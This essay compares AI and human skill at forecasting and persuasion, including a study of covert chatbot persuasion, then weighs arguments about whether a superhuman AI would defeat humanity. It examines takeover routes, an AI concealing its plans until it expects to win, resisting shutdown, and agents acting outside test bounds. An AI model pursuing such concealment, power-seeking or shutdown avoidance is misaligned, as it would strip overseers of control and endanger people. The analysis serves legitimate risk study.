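We should expect a near tie if AI forecasters have caught up with people and are about to overtake them, but also if both are close to a limit set by chance. The bots' improvement since 2025 fits both explanations, because they would have had to catch up in either case. The change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to distinguish between the two explanations (p = 0.784).

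The spring results suggest that at least one team had room to improve. If both had given the best possible probabilities, they would have had the same forecasts and therefore the same scores, but the gap between their scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Forecasts about AI itself provide another reason to doubt that everyone is near the limit. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September. Bad luck should cause errors in both directions, so repeated errors in the same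 direction suggest a mistake that forecasters could correct.

Market prices may not be the limit of accuracy either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives an average squared error of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. This is weak evidence, because the races are not 16 independent tests. In the races where the two forecasts differed most clearly, the superforecasters had given the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket had, and the Democrat won. A single national swing could explain all of those wins.

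AI forecasters probably still have room to improve, but we don't know how much. Even a perfect forecaster might beat the best people only slightly on questions like these. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting has therefore held so far, though by a much narrower margin than in 2025.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI has won persuasion contests much more clearly than either side has won forecasting contests. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss a British policy issue by text with either a person or an AI, without telling them which. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

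| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. For the last row, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

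The AI's advantage came from writing more and writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far the conversation shifted opinion, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

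In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

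### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The participants in those experiments had agreed to spend several minutes reading someone's arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. The researchers built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

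The hidden campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the hidden campaign had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received at least one hidden argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's.

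The timing favoured the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards. But even among people who had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the last 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was only 0.099 standard deviations. Users exposed to the campaign also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it. A company could tell its chatbot to argue more forcefully, but that would make the campaign easier to detect.

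The two studies are compatible, because skill made a large difference once someone was reading a long argument but could not make them start reading one. For mass persuasion, control over what people see may therefore matter more than the quality of the arguments.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion also still stands, because it covers only acts against people's own interests. They had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, arguing that people often donate voluntarily. Their reasoning looks weaker, though. They wrote that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, but in text conversations it seems to be why the debaters lost.

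### Stronger AI and better-equipped people

None of these experiments staged the contest that Barak and Edelman consider the right one, in which people can use AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from using AI-written text. Since the AI's advantage came from speed and volume, a debater with a similar AI could probably have matched it. This supports Barak and Edelman's point that people can borrow many of AI's strengths.

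People can use those strengths only while they have access to a good enough AI that does what they ask. The person in such a team may also stop being useful. Barak and Edelman write that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that the people presumably stopped helping once the programs got stronger. They expect running a company to be different because it is less predictable than chess. The experiments don't test that, because neither answering a question about an election nor having one conversation requires a long-term plan.

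Someone choosing between two actions needs to know what each would cause. That is harder to forecast than what will happen, which is all most tournament questions ask. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions about a year earlier, and that experts thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing cause and effect with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. An AI can practise this way only in a game or a good simulation, because real events such as elections can't be rerun.

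A much stronger persuader might also use methods that the experiments did not allow, such as spending months getting to know one official instead of ten minutes with each of a thousand strangers, or offering money as well as arguments. Average effects on opinions about basic income are a poor guide to how well those methods would work.

Barak and Edelman's main claim is about plans that take years, but the Metaculus questions from spring 2026 were all about events within a few months. Testing an AI's ten-year forecasts would take ten years, and by then much newer systems would have replaced that AI.

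## Whether a contest between humanity and superhuman AI has a predictable winner

Yudkowsky and Soares support their forecast with comparisons rather than tests like these, and their main comparison is with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that they couldn't predict Stockfish's moves in a game against them, because that would take at least as much chess skill as Stockfish has, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect the same of AI in the wider world, where the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward.

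The skill gap makes the winner predictable and the moves hard to predict. Anyone who could always predict Stockfish's next move could play as well as Stockfish. So the weaker side will often be surprised, and most of the surprises will be bad for it. Yudkowsky and Soares note in a footnote that the rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but nobody, including Stockfish, can work them all out. When Stockfish seems to blunder, a spectator should therefore suspect that they have missed something, and shouldn't lower their estimate of Stockfish's chances of winning.

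Chess offers a good answer to people who won't believe that an AI could win until someone explains how. An amateur would be wrong to refuse to bet on Stockfish without first seeing the winning moves. But skill makes an outcome predictable only if that outcome is achievable. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, because the game is a draw unless somebody makes a mistake.

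### Barnett's questions

In the 2024 discussion, someone asked Barnett why he didn't accept the Stockfish example. He answered that the argument was "dramatically underspecified" and asked, among other things:

- Why would building a superhuman AI mean playing a zero-sum game against it, in which each side can gain only what the other loses?
- Why would there be just two sides, with all the people on one and all the AIs on the other?
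- Would the AI want to win, or even be the kind of system that wants anything?
- Does winning mean getting more resources than people have, or killing everyone?

The rules of chess answer all four questions, but outside chess each answer has to be argued for. Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. In Smith's auctions, both sides gained from every sensible trade, even if one bargained better. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that power and resources help with almost any goal, which would put a powerful AI in conflict with people over them. Countries also compete for land and energy, yet they trade most of the time. However, trade protects only those who have something to offer. If AI could do everything people do at a lower cost, it would have little reason to pay them for their work, and they would have to live off property they might not be able to defend. Whether the game is zero-sum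 therefore depends partly on how much the AI still needs from people, which could change over time.

Whether the winner is predictable depends on what counts as winning, because an AI could take control without killing anyone. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), an AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and then uses it to cause a catastrophe. The model assumes that the first step alone is not a catastrophe. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. It would need only what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, enough capability to put human society at catastrophic risk. For example, an AI might start a war that destroyed both itself and most of civilisation, in which case a forecast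 of disaster would be correct even though nobody had won.

### Is the skill gap known or assumed?

We know that Stockfish is better than people at chess because people and programs have played a huge number of games under the same rules. There is no such record for humanity and a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares instead define the AI they are worried about as one that would exceed every human at almost every mental task and might become "smarter than humanity collectively", as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

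If that definition includes the ability to defeat everyone, the AI wins by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether anyone will build such an AI. If it covers only mental tasks, someone still has to show that being better at them is enough to defeat more than eight billion people who control the electricity supply.

The best evidence for a large gap is how quickly AI has passed people before. MIRI points out that in about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, went from random play to far above human level in three days. MIRI also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal has limited the size of human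 brains.

These are good reasons to expect that AI won't stop at human level, but we can't infer from them how much a given advantage in thinking would help in a conflict. Chips also have to switch a vast number of times to produce one sentence, so the ratio of switching speeds exaggerates how much faster an AI would think. The contests in forecasting and persuasion suggest that the gap can be large for one mental task and close to zero for another.

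According to Kraus, the book compares the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. That battle would certainly have a predictable winner, but modern soldiers are not much cleverer than the cavalrymen. They would win because of their machine guns and aircraft, which took many people more than a century to develop. The comparison shows what a big lead in weapons can do, but not how quickly an AI could get such a lead or whether people would notice in time to stop it.

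People would also have a large head start. Unlike Stockfish, which starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent, a new AI would own no weapons, factories or power stations. Shin Jin-seo needed only two extra stones to beat KataGo, but nobody knows how much of an advantage the world's armies and infrastructure would give people against a superhuman AI.

An AI that was only slightly more skilled than humanity could behave well until it expected to win a conflict, so most conflicts that happened would favour the AI. I think this is the best reason to give the AI high odds in a conflict without knowing how large the skill gap will be.

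Waiting has risks for the AI too, because its developers might discover its plans or replace it with a newer model that has different aims. It could also misjudge its chances, as KataGo did when it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in games it was about to lose.

### What the AI would be aiming for

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting events and steering toward outcomes. Two minds that keep getting better at predicting the same thing will come to agree, because predictions can be checked against what happens. But two minds that are equally good at steering may pursue completely different outcomes, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war.

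They support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it implies that an agent that prefers some outcomes to others either wastes resources or acts as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function. The utility function gives each outcome a value and so determines what the agent would trade for what. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get higher values.

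This makes AI more worrying, but it also removes part of the basis for the chess forecast. We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers chose it. Even if an AI will achieve its goal, we can't predict a particular outcome without knowing what that goal is.

MIRI answers that very different goals would lead to the same conflict. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody turns it off or changes the goal, and if it controls more resources. So a forecaster who didn't know the AI's goal could still predict that it would try to take power, just as we can predict that the pendulum will stop at one of the magnets without knowing which one.

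The argument is strongest for large or open-ended goals. An AI that cared only about finishing a translation by Friday would gain little from seizing a power station. MIRI expects companies to build more ambitious systems because customers want AI that can complete long projects, which requires persisting through obstacles. That is plausible, but persistence doesn't have to include resisting the people in charge. Many employees work on a project for months and still stop when their manager cancels it.

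The two sides also disagree about which goals training would produce. MIRI compares training with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that modern junk food exploits. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check the results and introduce new tests. AI companies also have to sell useful products and obey the law.

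Counting goals can't settle this, because developers don't pick a goal at random. Even if most conceivable goals would be bad for people, the answer depends on how much training narrows the range, and nobody has been able to test that yet for a superhuman AI.

### A game without fixed rules

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a human opponent can't stop Stockfish from winning, "short of turning Stockfish off". That exception hardly matters in chess, but turning the AI off is one of the first things people would try in a conflict with it.

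Open-ended rules may favour the cleverer side, because there are more moves to discover and the weaker side can't prepare for the ones it hasn't thought of. But people could do things that no chess player can, such as cutting off the supply of chips or getting help from another AI. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the bounds of a test, so developers can't count on an AI to follow the rules they set.

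Whoever benefits, open rules weaken the forecast, because Stockfish's record covers only games in which neither player could do anything except move pieces.

Real-world actions also take time. Stockfish can examine millions of positions before it moves, but an inventor usually has to build something to find out whether it works. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to overcome this delay by running simulations, learning more from existing data, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research. But some of the inventions in the book's takeover story, such as microscopic factories that copy themselves, might still be difficult, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

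### One irreversible step or many

A small advantage makes the winner predictable only in a long contest, so it matters whether people would lose control in a single step. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls the usual view, that they would, the decisive hypothesis. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The alternative is that many smaller harms could build up to the same result.

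If everything depended on one attempt, the forecast could be no more certain than the AI's chance of succeeding in it. Several attempts would help the AI only if it could survive its failures. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. With unlimited attempts, the AI would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 of them. But if each failure also gave people an even chance of shutting down all such AIs for good, its total chance of ever succeeding would be only

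0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on how people would react to a failed attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks that claim would need a book of its own. In their takeover story, an AI starts a plague that lasts for years without anybody suspecting it, and Kraus finds it implausible that society would take so little notice of the warning signs.

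Kraus also questions whether there will be a single point of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods tested on weak AIs could fail on the first AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody can safely test that AI. This would be a serious problem if AI improved in one big jump. With smaller jumps, each generation could help check the next, although even a small improvement might be enough to let an AI hide what it was doing.

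*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any battle or secret plan. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaced those workers, most of them would lose the income that lets them influence what companies produce. A government that got its taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

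In this account, companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to companies that didn't. The companies that replaced people would then have more money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to pass laws against replacing people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to influence what happens to them, or even to meet their basic needs.

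This argument avoids most of Barnett's questions because it doesn't assume two unified sides, an AI that wants to win, or a known skill gap in war. It does assume that selection keeps favouring the same thing and that the pressure lasts until the outcome arrives. Those conditions made fitness predictable in Lenski's flasks, where the food stayed the same every day. In an economy, people can change what selection favours, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing the money, or by requiring a human signature on important decisions.

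People would also have years to notice the problem. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system would weaken the others, so people might lose their influence over all of them together. But the connections between systems could also help people keep their influence. If voters kept control of the government, they could use it to protect their incomes, and use those incomes to maintain their political influence. The pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe is real, but their argument doesn't establish how strong it is compared with what people would do about it.

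### Copies, resources and other AIs

Early gains could compound more strongly for AI than for people. It takes years to train a human expert, while a company can copy an AI as soon as it has the computers to run it. Copies can earn money to pay for more computers. They can also do AI research, which might produce better AIs that do the research faster. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) that the first six months after full automation of AI research could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so. He calls the evidence very uncertain, because research may get harder and computing power may run short.

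With increasing returns, it can be easy to predict that someone will get far ahead but hard to predict who. Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference which company's AI gets ahead, because they expect any of them to be fatal. But an AI with a big lead would at first be ahead of other AIs as well as people, and it is not obvious whose side the other AIs would take.

Kraus suggests that there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence emerges, and that many of them might help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the AIs could cooperate with one another instead. Much depends on how alike the AIs are, because copies of the same model could all fail to detect the same plot.

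### Many routes with shared preconditions

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists four scenarios in which an AI gains a decisive advantage and says they can be combined. For example, an AI that had slowly acquired a lot of power could later find a way to make itself much more capable. The 2019 chapter includes a "hardware overhang", in which so much computing power already exists that a new AI can immediately run very fast or in many copies. It also includes groups of AIs that gain power together.

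An AI might not have to escape. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, gives five reasons why people might free one: to make money or keep up with competitors, to commit crimes or terrorism, because they think it has a right to freedom, because they are sure it is safe, or because they are desperate, for example if they are dying. A company could also officially limit an AI to giving advice but always follow that advice, because no employee wants to risk their job by overruling it.

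Blocking one of these routes would leave the others open, which favours the AI. But the routes are not independent. Nearly all of Sotala's takeover routes need an AI that is capable enough to use them and has aims that conflict with ours. As with the inventors' shared precondition, adding more such routes can't raise their combined chance of success above the chance that those conditions hold. Even gradual disempowerment has a precondition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of it assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so a long halt would undermine them too.

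*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that people could misuse an AI that did exactly what they told it to, so solving the problem of AI's goals would remove only one of several risks. Risks that don't depend on the AI's aims, such as misuse, add to the total chance of a catastrophe but not to the chance that an AI defeats humanity.

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). In each case, the AI would have to intend great harm and have both access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND found extinction possible but extremely difficult to cause, with diseases a bigger threat than the other two.

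Human extinction is difficult to cause, partly because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 830,000 alive, many of them in isolated places. To keep running, an AI would also have to replace the workers who run its power stations before it killed them.

RAND's study is better evidence about extinction than about who would win a conflict, since an AI could take control while most people were still alive. It also considers only methods people already know about. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superhuman AI could find others, as Stockfish finds moves its opponents miss. They may be right, but the possibility that such methods exist doesn't establish how likely they are or how long an AI would need to find them.

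### Three separate probabilities

The chance that a superhuman AI defeats humanity is the product of three others: the chance that someone builds it, the chance that its aims then conflict with ours badly enough for it to try to take control, and the chance that it wins if it tries. The Stockfish argument is mainly about the last of these. Suppose the chances are 90%, 50% and 95%:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.43.

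These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that someone can be almost certain the AI would win a conflict and still think it probably won't take over. The next table varies them one at a time. The last row groups five separate estimates from one online reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Assumption | Someone builds it | Its aims conflict with ours | It wins | All three |
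|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 50% | 95% | 43% |
| The AI is certain to win | 90% | 50% | 100% | 45% |
| A conflict of aims is unlikely | 90% | 10% | 95% | 9% |
| People probably refuse to build it | 30% | 50% | 95% | 14% |
| Reviewer's estimates | 90% | 9% | 32% | 2.6% |

The reviewer thinks a superhuman AI would have an 80% chance of being able to kill or disempower everyone. The figure in the table is 32% because the reviewer also sees a 60% chance that the AI would first fail at something alarming enough to make people shut it down. Raising the 32% to 100% would increase the total only to about 8%, while raising the 9% for the AI's aims to 95% would increase it to 27%. The reviewer therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more about the AI's aims than about who would win.

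MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene soon. For the product of the three chances to be that high, each must be above 90%, and they must average at least about 97%. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional on the first event, but the other two still need separate arguments.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too small, because anyone can get a low total by adding enough steps, especially if they treat each one as independent. The reviewer gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing safe aims, and gives better methods a 70% chance of doing so if ordinary training fails. But if ordinary training failed, it would probably be because the problem is hard, so the better methods would be less likely to work too. If their chance of success in that case were 30%, the reviewer's total would rise from 2.6% to about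 6%.

### Estimates in late 2026

Christiano's recent estimates depend on dates and on developers' choices. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto, from 9 to 11 November. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that nobody could stop them any more than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it.

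| Date in 2026 | Chance of a takeover or irreversible loss of control | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4% within one year, 15% within three | All things considered |
| 9 November | "Something like a coin flip" within three years | Development continues as fast as possible |
| 16 November | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" within one year | None stated |
| 16 November | "Significantly more" than 10% within one year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them down much |

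The coin flip comes from the first lecture, as quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), and the last two rows come from an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026). Some reports leave out the conditions. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarises the view as a 50% chance of disaster at full speed and omits the three-year limit. According to the subtitle of *Driverless*, Christiano says that AI "will probably kill most of us". In the quoted passage, he says that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That could be true even if their chance of dying that way were well under 50%, because the remaining risk is split between heart disease, cancer and other causes.

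Reports also differ on how soon the danger begins, apparently because Christiano gave a different range in each lecture. Wells quotes "the next six to 12 months" from the first, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes "the next six to 18 months" from the second.

It is unclear how far the board member changed his mind between September and November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives a rounder number than he did. His earlier estimate of 4% is proportionally closer to 10% (a factor of 2.5) than to 1% (a factor of 4), so someone who still believed it could also have called the risk more like 10% than 1%. He did say he had become more worried, partly because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and he thought research on AI itself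 might speed up in the same way.

The September figures also imply that the annual risk rises. If the risk of takeover is 4% in the first year and 15% over three years, it must average about 6% a year in the second and third years, given no takeover before each year begins. In November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow.

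Other people give much lower figures. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Superforecasters have usually put the risk of extinction below 1%, though they have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. These figures can't be compared directly with Christiano's estimate, because a takeover could leave people alive and the survey came before three years of rapid progress. MIRI's figure of more than 90% is for extinction alone, but it applies only if governments do little to prevent it.

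Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that didn't. He told Patel that fixing security would take months, perhaps as long as a year. If the companies paused, his coin-flip estimate would no longer apply, even if he is right that people would have very little chance against a superintelligence.
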